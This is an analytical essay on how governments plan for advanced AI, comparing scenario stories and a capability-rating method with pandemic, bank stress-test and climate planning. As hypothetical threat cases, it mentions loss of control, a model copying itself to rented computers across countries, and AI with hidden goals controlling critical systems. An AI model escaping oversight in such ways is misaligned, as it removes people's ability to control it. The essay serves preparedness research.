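Writing out a plan as a story can reveal problems in it, as two of the alternatives in the appendix to *AI 2040* show. In Plan C, the leading American company uses part of its lead to work on safety. The US government looks for an international agreement, but it won't let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, and China won't accept a deal it can't check. The company pauses anyway, then resumes when its competitors catch up. In Plan B, the United States merges its leading AI companies into one project and sabotages China's. Other countries ask how they can verify what the Americans are doing, and get no satisfactory answer.

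Both of these plans fail to reassure other countries because the United States will not let foreign inspectors in. This problem is easy to miss when each plan is summarized in one sentence, but it shows up when the plan is written out in full. Plan A deals with it by having each side inspect the other from the first year. An American president might not agree to that, but the story makes it obvious that the question has to be asked.

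A story can test a plan only against the difficulties written into it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the US government never takes over the AI companies in the story, although it has the legal powers and strong political motives to do so. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten asked how the plan would change if recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, slowed or stalled. Another objected that the United States makes only good decisions. Scott Alexander had already called the plan "a wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, so that objection matters less than the question about slower progress, which a planner has to be ready for.

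### Testing measures against many scenarios

A planner can instead judge each measure by how it performs across many scenarios. Robust decision making, a method from the early 2000s, looks for choices that work acceptably in a wide range of futures, even if they are not the best for the most likely one. Capability-based planning applies a similar idea to defence and emergencies. Planners work out what a government must be able to do without assuming which attack or disaster it will face.

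Mengesha and colleagues combine the two methods for AI. They begin with four classes of threat: people losing control of AI, a small group using AI to seize power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they choose three questions, each with two possible answers. For loss of control, they ask whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible or intangible, and whether recursive self-improvement has taken place. The three questions give eight combinations of answers, and they aim to find a scenario for each. If several scenarios fit a combination, they use a more severe one.

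This procedure is meant to limit bias in the choice of scenarios. The US government drew up a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, and the list was skewed towards terrorism because 12 of the scenarios concerned it. Four classes of eight AI scenarios would make 32, but Mengesha and colleagues give a total of 28 in one place and 29 in another.

They then list 65 capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing an AI model or cutting off its deployment. For every scenario, a rater asks three yes-or-no questions about each capability:

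- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable: could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it?

The rater also scores the capability from 1 to 3 on effectiveness, where 3 means that it changes the course of the crisis, and on harmful side effects, where 1 means that it requires only money and effort.

The second question is about lead time. If a government needs six months to acquire the power to shut down a data centre, it cannot use that power in a two-week crisis unless it prepares beforehand.

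A measure's rating can depend on when the government acts. Suppose that a model copies itself to rented computers on Monday, the company notices on Wednesday, and the copies have spread to ten countries a week later. A government cannot act on Monday because it does not know about the problem. The rater therefore judges how effective a shutdown would be on Wednesday, when a well-meaning government would first both know that it should act and be able to. The shutdown counts as deployable if an unprepared government could arrange it before the copies spread.

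Governments with different priorities can use the same finished table of ratings. Mengesha and colleagues describe five decision rules that each rank capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they pass a test.

| Decision rule | When a capability passes in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Strict effectiveness | It changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
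| Misuse-averse | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Minimax | It helps at least partly and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case insurance | It passes the minimax test in a scenario that threatens humanity's survival |

"No-regret" has a narrower meaning here than in the sorting above. All the scenarios are crises, so a capability can pass the test in every one and still be a waste of money if no crisis happens for twenty years. Some of the capabilities at the top of this ranking may therefore be hedges.

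### Results of the pilot

Mengesha and colleagues have tried the method only on a small scale. They rated 13 of the 65 capabilities across 28 scenarios, which covers 364 of the 1,820 combinations. No more than two people rated each capability. They do not hold strongly to the results and treat them as an illustration of what the method could show.

Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most of the rules. If a full study confirmed this, a government could start on coordination before agreeing on its priorities. The exception was the strict effectiveness rule, because coordination helps a little in most crises but rarely decides the outcome. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in only one of 28 scenarios (4%), while containing an AI's deployment passed in nine (32%).

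Only one of the 13 capabilities was generally available without preparation. The shortfall between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for seizures of power, but 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Governments already have laboratories, public health agencies and cybersecurity teams that can help with biological attacks and cyberattacks. A government with little time might therefore do more good by preparing for loss of control, where it could improvise less.

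Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, and Mengesha and colleagues conclude that one missing capability would make the response fail. If a government had a 90% chance of having each of the 12 ready, and the chances were independent, it would have a 28% chance of having them all ready. Even at 95% each, that chance would be 54%.

This result is hard to reconcile with the advice to fix coordination first. If a response to loss of control needs 12 capabilities, a government that funds only the two most widely useful ones gains no protection from that threat until it adds the other ten. However, asking raters for a yes-or-no answer on whether each capability is necessary probably exaggerates the problem. A government that shut down nine tenths of an escaped model's copies would not have solved the crisis, but it might have gained a week to find the rest.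 If raters could record partial success, they would probably judge fewer capabilities strictly necessary.

The method also still relies on probabilities, though it seems to avoid them, because counting every scenario equally treats them all as equally likely. In a full set of eight loss-of-control scenarios, four involve recursive self-improvement, so the count gives it a 50% chance. Suppose one capability helps in only those four scenarios, while another helps in only three of the other four. The first ranks higher because it helps in 50% of scenarios and the second in 37.5%. If the chance of recursive self-improvement were 25%, the first would have a 25% chance of helping and the second a 56% chance, so the second would rank higher.

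Mengesha and colleagues accept that their choice of scenarios implicitly assigns weights, but they prefer this to returning to predictions. A planner can combine the two approaches by repeating the count with weights of 10%, 25% and 50% for early arrival. This would show which capabilities rank highly at all three weights, and only those whose rank changes would depend on the forecast.

### One detailed story or many short ones

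Mengesha and colleagues say that planning "cannot simply follow the modal forecast" and must account for the whole range of possibilities. There is a good case for this when choosing measures, because AI will probably not have arrived by the most likely arrival year, as in Kokotajlo's March forecast, and any particular story set in that year is less likely still. If a government chose all its capabilities to suit one such story, it would probably have the wrong ones for the crisis it actually faced.

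Supporters of scenario scrutiny could reply that short scenarios make measures look better than they are. Joint international action ranks near the top in the pilot, but the raters ask what a well-meaning government would do if it already had the capability, so a government's refusal to cooperate does not lower the measure's rating. Plans B and C in *AI 2040* fail because of that kind of refusal. A planner who relied only on the ratings could spend years preparing for joint action without discovering that the United States would not admit inspectors.

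A planner can use both methods. The table of ratings is better for deciding which measures deserve attention, because no single story includes enough kinds of crisis, while a detailed story is better for finding out how one of those measures might fail. Both take a long time. The AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on Plan A, and a full set of ratings would take thousands of expert judgements. A small agency could instead rate twenty measures in ten scenarios, then write a few pages about each of the best three, once with AI arriving in 2027 and once with it arriving in the 2030s.

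Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave out triggers, so the ratings do not show when to start, and the agency has to add lead times itself. Naming a lead institution might take three months, so it could be done well before the end of 2027. Authority to cut off computing power might require a new law, agreements with data-centre owners and trained staff, and take three years to establish. If so, the agency could not have it in 2027 under any baseline, and would have to start now to have it by the end of 2029.

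## Worst-case scenarios as planning baselines in pandemics, banking and climate policy

Governments and regulators have planned for severe scenarios for decades, and their experience gives some idea of what might happen if an organisation adopted an early AI date as its planning baseline. British pandemic planners, American bank regulators and climate researchers each relied on a scenario that was not presented as likely. The results differed greatly, and the severity of the scenarios explains little of the difference.

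### How Britain set its influenza scenario

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, officials in the UK Cabinet Office compiled a classified National Risk Assessment of emergencies that might happen within five years. They wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario for each type of emergency. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024), each scenario had to be "a challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk", represent the likely consequences well enough to plan from, and pass a threshold of likelihood.

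In 2014 and 2016, officials set the threshold very low, excluding scenarios with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. A planner who uses minimax regret needs a plausibility threshold of this kind, but one this low leaves many scenarios to choose from. A 25% chance that expert-level AI will arrive by the end of 2027 is thousands of times higher than the threshold, and influenza pandemics of very different severity would also pass it.

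The Department of Health used past pandemics to decide how severe a pandemic to plan for. Its *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011) assumed that up to half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. In the UK's 2020 population of 67 million, that would mean up to 837,500 deaths. The department was in effect planning for the worst of the 20th century's three pandemics, since the 1918 pandemic killed 2–3% of those who caught it, while those of 1957 and 1968 killed 0.1–0.4%.

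When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his officials told him that the chance of a pandemic was 3% a year, based on those three pandemics, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. But the 3% includes mild pandemics. Only one of the three was about as deadly as the scenario, so the same record suggests that the chance of a pandemic that severe is roughly 1% a year. If a stockpile cost £50m a year and helped only in a severe pandemic, it would have to prevent £5bn of harm in that pandemic to justify its cost if the annual chance were 1%, but only about £1.7bn if it were 3%. Hancock could easily have taken 3% to be the chance of 750,000 deaths, just as a reader of *AI 2027* can take the probability of its date to be the probability of its whole plot.

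The department asked local planners to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths, possibly within 15 weeks, which was 28–42% of the 750,000 in the worst case. It chose the lower range because it thought that a virus that both spread very widely and killed many of its victims was fairly improbable, though it could not say how improbable. In the 2016 risk assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, officials explained that the national government would have to help with anything more extreme. The worst case was thus only partly a planning baseline, and a contingency plan had to cover the rest.

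The department also gave planners figures for hospital care and staff absence. Up to 4% of the people who fell ill would need hospital care, and at the peak 15–20% of staff might be absent on any given day, or 30–35% in small teams. The department published a single set of figures partly so that a hospital, a council and a ministry could all prepare for the same event. Planners lose some of this advantage when they switch to several scenarios.

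The department stated that its assumptions were not a prediction. It had learned during the 2009 swine flu pandemic that many people took "reasonable" to mean "likely", partly because nobody had told them how unlikely the scenario was. Swine flu killed fewer than 0.025% of the people who caught it, a hundredth of the rate in the plan. In part of the 2016 assessment released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), officials also warned that pandemics significantly worse than the scenario were possible.

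### What the plan missed in 2020

Covid-19 killed over 200,000 people in the UK, according to the UK Government's *Introduction and principles* (2026), part of its new pandemic strategy. This is far below the worst case and close to the bottom of the range for local planners. The comparison is rough, because the deaths were spread over a much longer period and lockdowns and vaccines prevented more. The planners' scenarios included a death toll this high, but from a different disease.

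The risk assessments contained only two scenarios for infectious diseases. One was pandemic influenza. The other was a new disease that would stay small, which the health department based on the outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus, in 2002–03. The Inquiry gives these figures:

| Assessment | Deaths from influenza | Deaths from a new disease | Cases of a new disease |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
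| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2019 the influenza scenario had about 4,000 times as many deaths as the other scenario, and no scenario covered the range in between. A new coronavirus that spread around the world matched neither. Several witnesses to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry called the pandemic a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The Inquiry disagreed, because the SARS and MERS coronaviruses had already shown that such a pandemic was possible.

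Because of this gap, health officials had no plan to expand testing, contact tracing and isolation for a pandemic. Their existing systems were designed only for small outbreaks of dangerous diseases. Mengesha and colleagues add that the influenza planners failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the virus. Preparation for the smaller scenario was also weaker than it appeared. Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in the risk assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan, never received one, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

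The scenario also left out the effects of any response, because planners could not know in advance how well a response would work. That is a sensible way to measure how dangerous a disease is, but it encouraged officials to treat the deaths as inevitable and to plan how to cope with them. In the 2011 strategy, they assumed that the virus would spread whatever they did, and that local measures could not even "buy time". Hancock called this a "flawed doctrine" and thought it did more harm than planning for the wrong virus. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, agreed that the government had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but thought it still needed a plan for when everything else failed. GO-Science's AI scenarios also leave out British policy responses, so a ministry that used one as a baseline could make the same mistake and prepare only for the aftermath.

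The strategy's economic estimate had the same weakness. The department assumed that half of all employees would miss about a week and a half of work, or 3.5% of a working year. With GDP at £1.6 trillion, it put the loss at £28bn. GDP fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. The eventual cost to the government, though a different measure, will exceed £376bn. The department had counted the cost of illness but not of keeping healthy people at home. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury from 2010 to 2016, told the Inquiry that no Western finance ministry he knew of had planned for that.

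### Severity and type

The department would have gained far more from adding a second disease to its baseline than from assuming fewer deaths, so its experience is poor evidence against planning for severe cases. If it had halved the number of deaths in its influenza scenario, it would have needed fewer antiviral drugs and less mortuary space, but it would still have had no large-scale contact tracing. If it had instead kept the 750,000 influenza deaths and added an equally deadly coronavirus, planners would have had to ask how to control a disease with no vaccine and no proven drug.

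The two faults are partly connected. Planners expected influenza to spread so quickly that containment looked hopeless, which made it easier to ignore prevention. A severe AI scenario could have a similar effect. If planners assume that superintelligence arrives a few months after expert-level AI and that nobody can stop it, most measures look useless, and they might not consider the ones that would work in a slower crisis.

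Focusing on the worst case can also delay action. Mark Sedwill, head of the civil service in early 2020, told the Covid Inquiry that the government was slow to act because it concentrated too much on whether the reasonable worst case was likely (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*). Ministers can lose time debating the probability of one scenario when several milder ones would call for the same first steps.

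Nobody updated the strategy between its publication in November 2011 and the pandemic. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that it needed a "refresh", but they had only minor changes in mind. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers abandoned the strategy and improvised. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, later suggested that such documents should carry an expiry date.

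### The Inquiry's advice and the government's response

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario and assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk. It also wanted planners to consider prevention, how emergencies can make each other worse, and what the country can actually do. It recommended that the government substantively reassess the resulting strategy at least every three years.

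Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that her team did not have the capacity to plan for several pandemics. This is a serious objection, because a team that writes ten thin plans may be worse prepared than one that writes a single good one. Whitty's answer was to prepare "building blocks" useful in many emergencies, such as laboratories and trained staff, and to combine them once the disease was known. Planners then need the scenarios mainly to find out which building blocks are missing, and can write fewer detailed plans.

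The Inquiry also recommended giving less weight to likelihood, because nobody can estimate it confidently for rare events and unlikely events can still do enormous harm. That is good advice for a planner who would otherwise prepare only for the most likely disaster, but a department with a limited budget still needs probabilities to decide whether to spend £50m on pandemics or floods.

In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) broadly agreed with the Inquiry's recommendations. It said it now updated its risk assessment several times a year and was writing plans for individual catastrophic risks, with trigger points for when a risk might become catastrophic. It rejected the proposal to stop putting a single department in charge of each such risk, but gave the Cabinet Office a larger role. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid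 Inquiry report*, ministers also avoided creating the independent statutory body that the Inquiry's chair had thought most important. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) lists its progress and marks the recommendation on simpler structures as closed, but not the one on risk assessment.

The new approach keeps the severe case but prepares for more types of disease. The Department of Health and Social Care told a parliamentary committee that since 2022 the worst case had not been tied to a particular disease, and that planners now considered five routes of transmission: air, food and water, touch, blood or sex, and animals such as mosquitoes. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026), published in March, replaced the 2011 document. Its worst case is a respiratory pandemic in which half the population falls ill, 1.34 million people need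 hospital treatment and 840,000 die if nobody acts to reduce the harm. The deaths amount to about 2.4% of those who fall ill, almost the same proportion as in the 2011 document.

It is too early to say whether this will work better. In the national exercise Pegasus, the government deliberately tested a different kind of pandemic from previous ones, but the full findings are not due until this winter. Many of the improvements in England are due by 2030. The UK Government acknowledges that acting early will sometimes mean mounting a large response to an outbreak that never becomes a pandemic.

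### How the Federal Reserve tests banks

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, tests every year whether large banks could keep lending through a severe recession. It estimates each bank's losses, revenues and remaining capital under the "severely adverse scenario", a hypothetical recession that lasts about two years. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Final Supervisory Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) explains that the results help determine how much capital the banks must hold.

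Federal Reserve officials follow published guides when they write the scenario. Under the guide for unemployment, the rate normally rises by three to five percentage points, or by more if necessary to reach 10%. It rose to 10% in both recent scenarios, by 5.9 points in 2025 and 5.5 points in 2026. The scenario therefore becomes harsher, relative to the starting point, when the economy is doing well. This makes banks build up capital in good times, when they might otherwise expect those times to continue. The Federal Reserve already had a guide for house prices. Its *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications* describe a proposal to add guides for other variables, as well as an updated economic model that officials used for the 2026 scenario.

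The Federal Reserve (2026) gives these figures for the last two scenarios:

| Measure | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---:|---:|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in GDP | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Lowest three-month interest rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The Federal Reserve (2026) said that its 2026 stress test scenarios "are not forecasts". Banks take them seriously anyway, because the test results affect how much they can lend or pay to shareholders.

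The main measure is a bank's common equity, roughly the money its shareholders could lose before anyone else does, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. The Federal Reserve calculates how far this ratio would fall in the scenario and adds a year of planned dividends. The result, or 2.5% if that is higher, is the bank's stress capital buffer, which it must hold on top of a minimum of 4.5%. (The largest banks have a further surcharge.) For example, a bank whose ratio falls from 12% to 8.5% and whose dividends are worth 0.5% has a buffer of 4%, so it must hold 8.5% in total. If it has $400bn of risk-weighted assets, that is $34bn. It would have to hold $4bn more if a harsher scenario lowered its ratio by another percentage point.

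Officials don't have to assign the recession a probability in this calculation. Someone still has to decide how severe it should be, and that choice implies a view about how much protection is worth its cost. But the banks can see what each additional point of severity would cost them, and they have a strong incentive to dispute a scenario they consider unreasonable.

The 2026 test projected total losses of nearly $708bn at 32 banks. Their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2%, well above the minimum. The fall was smaller than in recent years, even though share prices and commercial property did worse than in the 2025 scenario. Loan losses increased, but the models also projected more interest income, partly because the banks had been earning more. How demanding a test is therefore depends on the models as well as the severity of the scenario.

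### The dispute over the bank tests

Banks have complained for years that their requirements change too much from one test to the next and that they cannot properly examine the models. In December 2024, banking and business groups sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it should have sought public comment on its models and scenarios.

In April 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's stress-test results over two years. If a bank's capital ratio fell by 3 percentage points in one test and 5 in the next, its buffer would reflect a fall of 4 points. This would make planning easier for the bank, but if its loans had become riskier, it would have only half of the additional protection in the first year. In October, the Federal Reserve proposed opening its models and the design of its scenarios to public comment. Outsiders could then find errors, but banks that know the models well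 might buy assets whose risks the models underestimate.

The Federal Reserve decided in February 2026 to leave the existing buffers in place until 2027. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said that waiting for public feedback would give the Fed a chance to correct any deficiencies in the models, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The 2026 test went ahead but didn't set new requirements, so for a year the scenario has been only a stress test, with no direct effect on the main plan.

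The bank tests also rely heavily on one type of crisis. In both recent scenarios, interest rates fall sharply, which raises the value of bonds that banks already own, so the models show gains for some banks. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The annual test did not yet cover the bank, and a scenario with falling rates would not have revealed this weakness anyway. In 2024 the Federal Reserve ran additional scenarios in which rates rose, but the results did not affect capital requirements.

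Real recessions can also exceed the scenario. The severely adverse scenario for 2020 had unemployment peaking at 10%, but actual American unemployment reached almost 15% that April. The large banks survived, but the government gave households and businesses enormous support, so the banks' survival is only weak evidence that their buffers had been large enough.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

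Climate researchers estimate future warming by feeding pathways of greenhouse gases into climate models. In 2011 they published four Representative Concentration Pathways, named after the additional heating that each would produce by 2100. The highest was RCP8.5, with 8.5 watts per square metre. *RCP 8.5—A scenario of comparatively high greenhouse gas emissions* (Riahi et al., 2011) describes a world with a large population, slow technological progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. Even among published scenarios without climate policy, its emissions were near the 90th percentile.

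Many researchers and journalists nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual". It had no climate policy, so it was a natural comparison for pathways in which governments acted. Less extreme scenarios without policy were part of a fuller set of economic scenarios that the research community took several more years to finish. Modellers also found RCP8.5 convenient because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. People gradually came to treat a scenario of what could happen without policy as a forecast of what will happen if we carry on as we are.

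In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this. To follow RCP8.5, the world would have to increase its coal use about fivefold by 2100, which would take more coal than some estimates say is recoverable. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. They recommended that researchers include more plausible pathways and clearly label RCP8.5 as an unlikely worst case. They argued that exaggerating the likelihood of extreme warming could make the problem look harder to solve than it is.

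Others defended RCP8.5. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy, 2020) found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway, and argued that it was still the best match for existing policies up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match relied on uncertain estimates of land-use emissions, and that projected fossil fuel emissions were well below the pathway. Another defence is that warming could release additional carbon from forests and frozen ground, so atmospheric concentrations could be high even if human emissions were lower.

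The last argument is a good reason to keep studying very high warming. The match with past emissions is weaker evidence, because the pathways had not diverged much by 2020. Comparisons between *AI 2027* and real events have a similar limit. If AI progress keeps up with the scenario until AI does most of the research, that is only weak evidence that progress will then accelerate as much as the scenario assumes.

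Unlike the bank scenario, RCP8.5 was not designed for one particular decision, so people used it for very different ones. In England, the Environment Agency used it to set the sea-level rise that developers near the coast should allow for. A high case makes sense there, because a building may stand for a century and flood damage can far exceed the cost of a slightly higher foundation. It makes less sense for estimating the benefit of climate policy. A policy that limits warming to 2°C prevents 3°C of warming if the world would otherwise warm by 5°C, but only 1°C if it would otherwise warm by 3°C. An analyst who assumed the worst case of 5°C when 3°C was expected would overstate the warming avoided by a factor of three.

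The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, said in 2021 that emissions as high as RCP8.5's had a low likelihood. Modellers have a new set of seven scenarios for its next cycle of reports. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren et al.) sets out their design and describes the old high emissions as implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends. The new high scenario has lower emissions, another roughly follows existing policies, and a third has emissions that stay high for some time and then fall steeply. The scenarios' names mostly describe the level of emissions, which makes it harder to mistake one for "business as usual".

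### Four features of a useful worst case

The three fields can be compared on whether planners said the scenario was not a forecast, revised it on a fixed schedule, used more than one scenario, and linked it to a particular decision.

| Feature | UK influenza scenario | US bank scenario | RCP8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not a forecast" label | Yes | Yes | No clear label in much of its use |
| Fixed revision schedule | For the scenario, but not the strategy | Every year | No |
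| More than one scenario | Only one for a pandemic | Only one sets capital | Yes, but users often favoured one |
| Link to a decision | Partial, through local capacity | Direct, but suspended until 2027 | None built in |

Labelling a scenario as a worst case is easy, but the label did not prevent misunderstandings about influenza in 2009. It would probably work better with a rough probability beside it. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) still states that its worst cases are not predictions, but a hospital manager cannot tell from that how seriously to take them. *AI 2027* also needed clarification after publication about what its date meant.

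Regular reviews help only if they can change the plan. The Department of Health said in 2011 that it reviewed its worst case every year. The number of deaths it assumed hardly changed in the following decade, and nobody used the reviews to ask whether influenza was still the right disease to plan for or whether the strategy made sense. The Federal Reserve's annual revision of its stress-test scenarios had more effect because new test results normally led to new capital requirements.

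Using several scenarios helps if they differ in ways that would change what planners do. In Britain, planning for one influenza pandemic with 500,000 deaths and another with 750,000 would have added little, while including a coronavirus scenario would have added a great deal. For an AI planner, the arrival of advanced AI in 2027 may call for nearly the same measures as its arrival in 2028. A slow loss of control and a sudden cyberattack would call for different measures, even if both happened in the same year.

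The link to a decision is probably the most valuable of the four, because it makes planners say what the scenario is for and gives the people who bear the cost a reason to challenge it. RCP8.5 was a reasonable high case for planning sea walls, but it had no such link, so analysts could also use it to forecast what would happen under ordinary policy, for which a high case was unreasonable. The bank scenario also shows a drawback of linking scenarios to decisions. When a lot of money depends on a scenario, the people who have to pay will press for a milder one, and the regulator has to judge whether they have found an error or just object to the expense.

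### Where AI differs

None of these planners has to build a baseline around an uncertain date. The Federal Reserve assumes in its annual stress test that a recession starts immediately, and banks hold their buffers all the time. Pandemic planners do not know when the next pandemic will come, but they treat the risk as fairly steady and try to stay ready. Climate planners can look up a scenario's sea level for 2050 or 2100, so they are mainly unsure how bad things will be by a known year.

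An AI agency could imitate the Federal Reserve by testing every year what would happen if expert-level AI arrived within the next twelve months. The test would show what the agency lacked at the time, without requiring it to choose an arrival date. But it would not show whether to start a six-year training programme, because the programme would show no benefit in the test until it was finished. For measures like that, the agency still needs a view about arrival in the 2030s. It also cannot assume that the yearly chance of arrival is constant, because on Kokotajlo's March distribution that chance peaks in the next presidential term.

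The other difference is that expert-level AI has never arrived before, so planners have no past cases from which to calculate a yearly probability or the usual amount of damage. The Department of Health could look up how many people died in 1918, and the Federal Reserve can compare its scenario with past recessions. British officials could at least defend their 3% by counting pandemics, but a 25% chance of expert-level AI by the end of 2027 depends on models of a process that nobody has observed from start to finish.

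A short record can also mislead. All three pandemics behind the 3% were influenza, which made it easier to assume that the next one would be too. AI planners have no comparable past events, but they have a few vivid stories, of which *AI 2027* is the best known. If they prepared only for a race between two countries in which one company leads and China steals its model, they could repeat the influenza planners' mistake with less evidence to justify it.

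## How AI scenarios have entered government and company planning

The influenza scenario affected what British hospitals and councils prepared for, and the Federal Reserve's scenario normally affects how much capital American banks hold. Decisions that an AI scenario has changed are harder to find. Ministers, officials and executives have read and discussed such scenarios, but they could do so without changing their plans.

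Better evidence would be a plan, a budget or a legal power that would have been different without the scenario. Timing alone does not show that the scenario made a difference. A ministry might discuss a scenario in March and fund a team of AI inspectors in June, but it might have decided to do so in January.

### The five British scenarios

In June 2026, the British Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which it developed with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

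| Scenario | Progress | What AI can do by 2030 | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | Outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, few job losses, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | The same | Many countries compete, and freely available models help attackers |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | Match most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, new jobs, shared safety standards among allies |
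| Transformation Economy | Continued | The same | Fairly safe AI replaces many office workers, and profits go overseas |
| Take-Off | Taken off | Outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and AI with hidden goals in control of critical systems |

AI keeps improving even in Slow Burn, where it writes nearly all code by 2030 and speeds up AI research without fully automating it. GO-Science also warns that slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough in the 2030s.

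Expert-level AI arrives in only one of the five scenarios, Take-Off, and not until 2029. If there is a 25% chance that it arrives by the end of 2027, there is at least a 25% chance that it arrives earlier than in any of the scenarios. A department could test its plans against all five without considering what would happen if it arrived in 2027 or 2028.

The department could move Take-Off forward by two years, which might change the test's result. A measure that takes three years and is started at the end of 2026 would be ready at the end of 2029, during Take-Off's first year. If expert-level AI arrived at the end of 2027, the measure would be two years late.

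### How GO-Science built them

GO-Science wrote its first set of scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts, and published it in April 2025. The team chose five uncertainties that mattered most for the future of AI and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed those that were implausible or contradicted themselves, leaving 13. The experts then voted for the five they thought were most diverse and informative.

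For the new set, GO-Science kept the method but separated job losses from adoption, because companies can use AI widely without replacing their workers. The six uncertainties are now capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The team rewrote the evidence and all the scenarios, and added a scenario called Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities.

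GO-Science did not estimate how likely any scenario is. It argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. The experts did not choose the scenarios for their likelihood, so the fact that expert-level AI arrives in one of the five does not make it 20% likely. If the team had replaced Open Frontier with a safer version of Take-Off, expert-level AI would have arrived in two of the five without any new evidence.

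Without a safer version of Take-Off, the test is also harder to interpret. Take-Off combines very capable AI with poor security, little international cooperation and American control of access. If a department's plan fails in this scenario, the cause could be the speed of progress or the hostile politics. The department could find out which by testing the plan against a scenario that combines Take-Off's AI with the cooperation in Augmented Growth. This would be a reasonable use of the set, since GO-Science encourages policy teams to develop more specific scenarios from it.

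### A shared baseline with five futures

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, hopes departments will use the scenarios as "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking", meaning a common set of futures rather than a single planning baseline. GO-Science says the document is not government policy.

A common set of scenarios can still prevent contradictions. Suppose the Treasury bases its tax forecast on something like Augmented Growth, while the welfare department prepares for something like Transformation Economy. The Treasury would then be counting on taxes from workers whom the welfare department expects to be unemployed. If both departments test their plans against the same five scenarios, they are more likely to notice this. But the scenarios do not help them decide which future to spend money preparing for.

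According to Global Government Forum's summary, GO-Science advises departments to work out what they would measure to know which future is approaching, and to look for changes that would be needed in several scenarios. It also suggests "backcasting", in which a team picks a future it wants and works backwards from 2030 to today. As with the AI inspectors, this gives a latest start date without a probability, but a department also has to prepare for futures it does not want.

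According to GO-Science, departments across government have used the earlier scenarios to test policies and still ask for them regularly. Officials have therefore worked through the scenarios and not just read them, but this does not show that any department changed its plans, budget or powers as a result.

### The two-year horizon and the likelihood floor

British officials assess emergencies separately, in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and its public version, the National Risk Register. Mengesha and colleagues report that the classified assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with an annual chance below 1 in 100,000. They argue that these rules exclude new and uncertain risks like those from advanced AI. Official documents support only part of their account.

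The two-year limit used to apply to all kinds of risk. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2020* (2020) covered the main risks of the following two years, intentional or not. In a House of Lords debate published as Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a member of the committee on risk planning complained that the government rarely looked more than two years ahead. The member had joined the committee hoping to examine extreme risks from technologies such as AI.

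The *National Risk Register 2025* (UK Government, 2025) assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years, and malicious risks such as terrorism and cyberattacks over two. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) keeps both periods and explains that malicious threats can change much more quickly.

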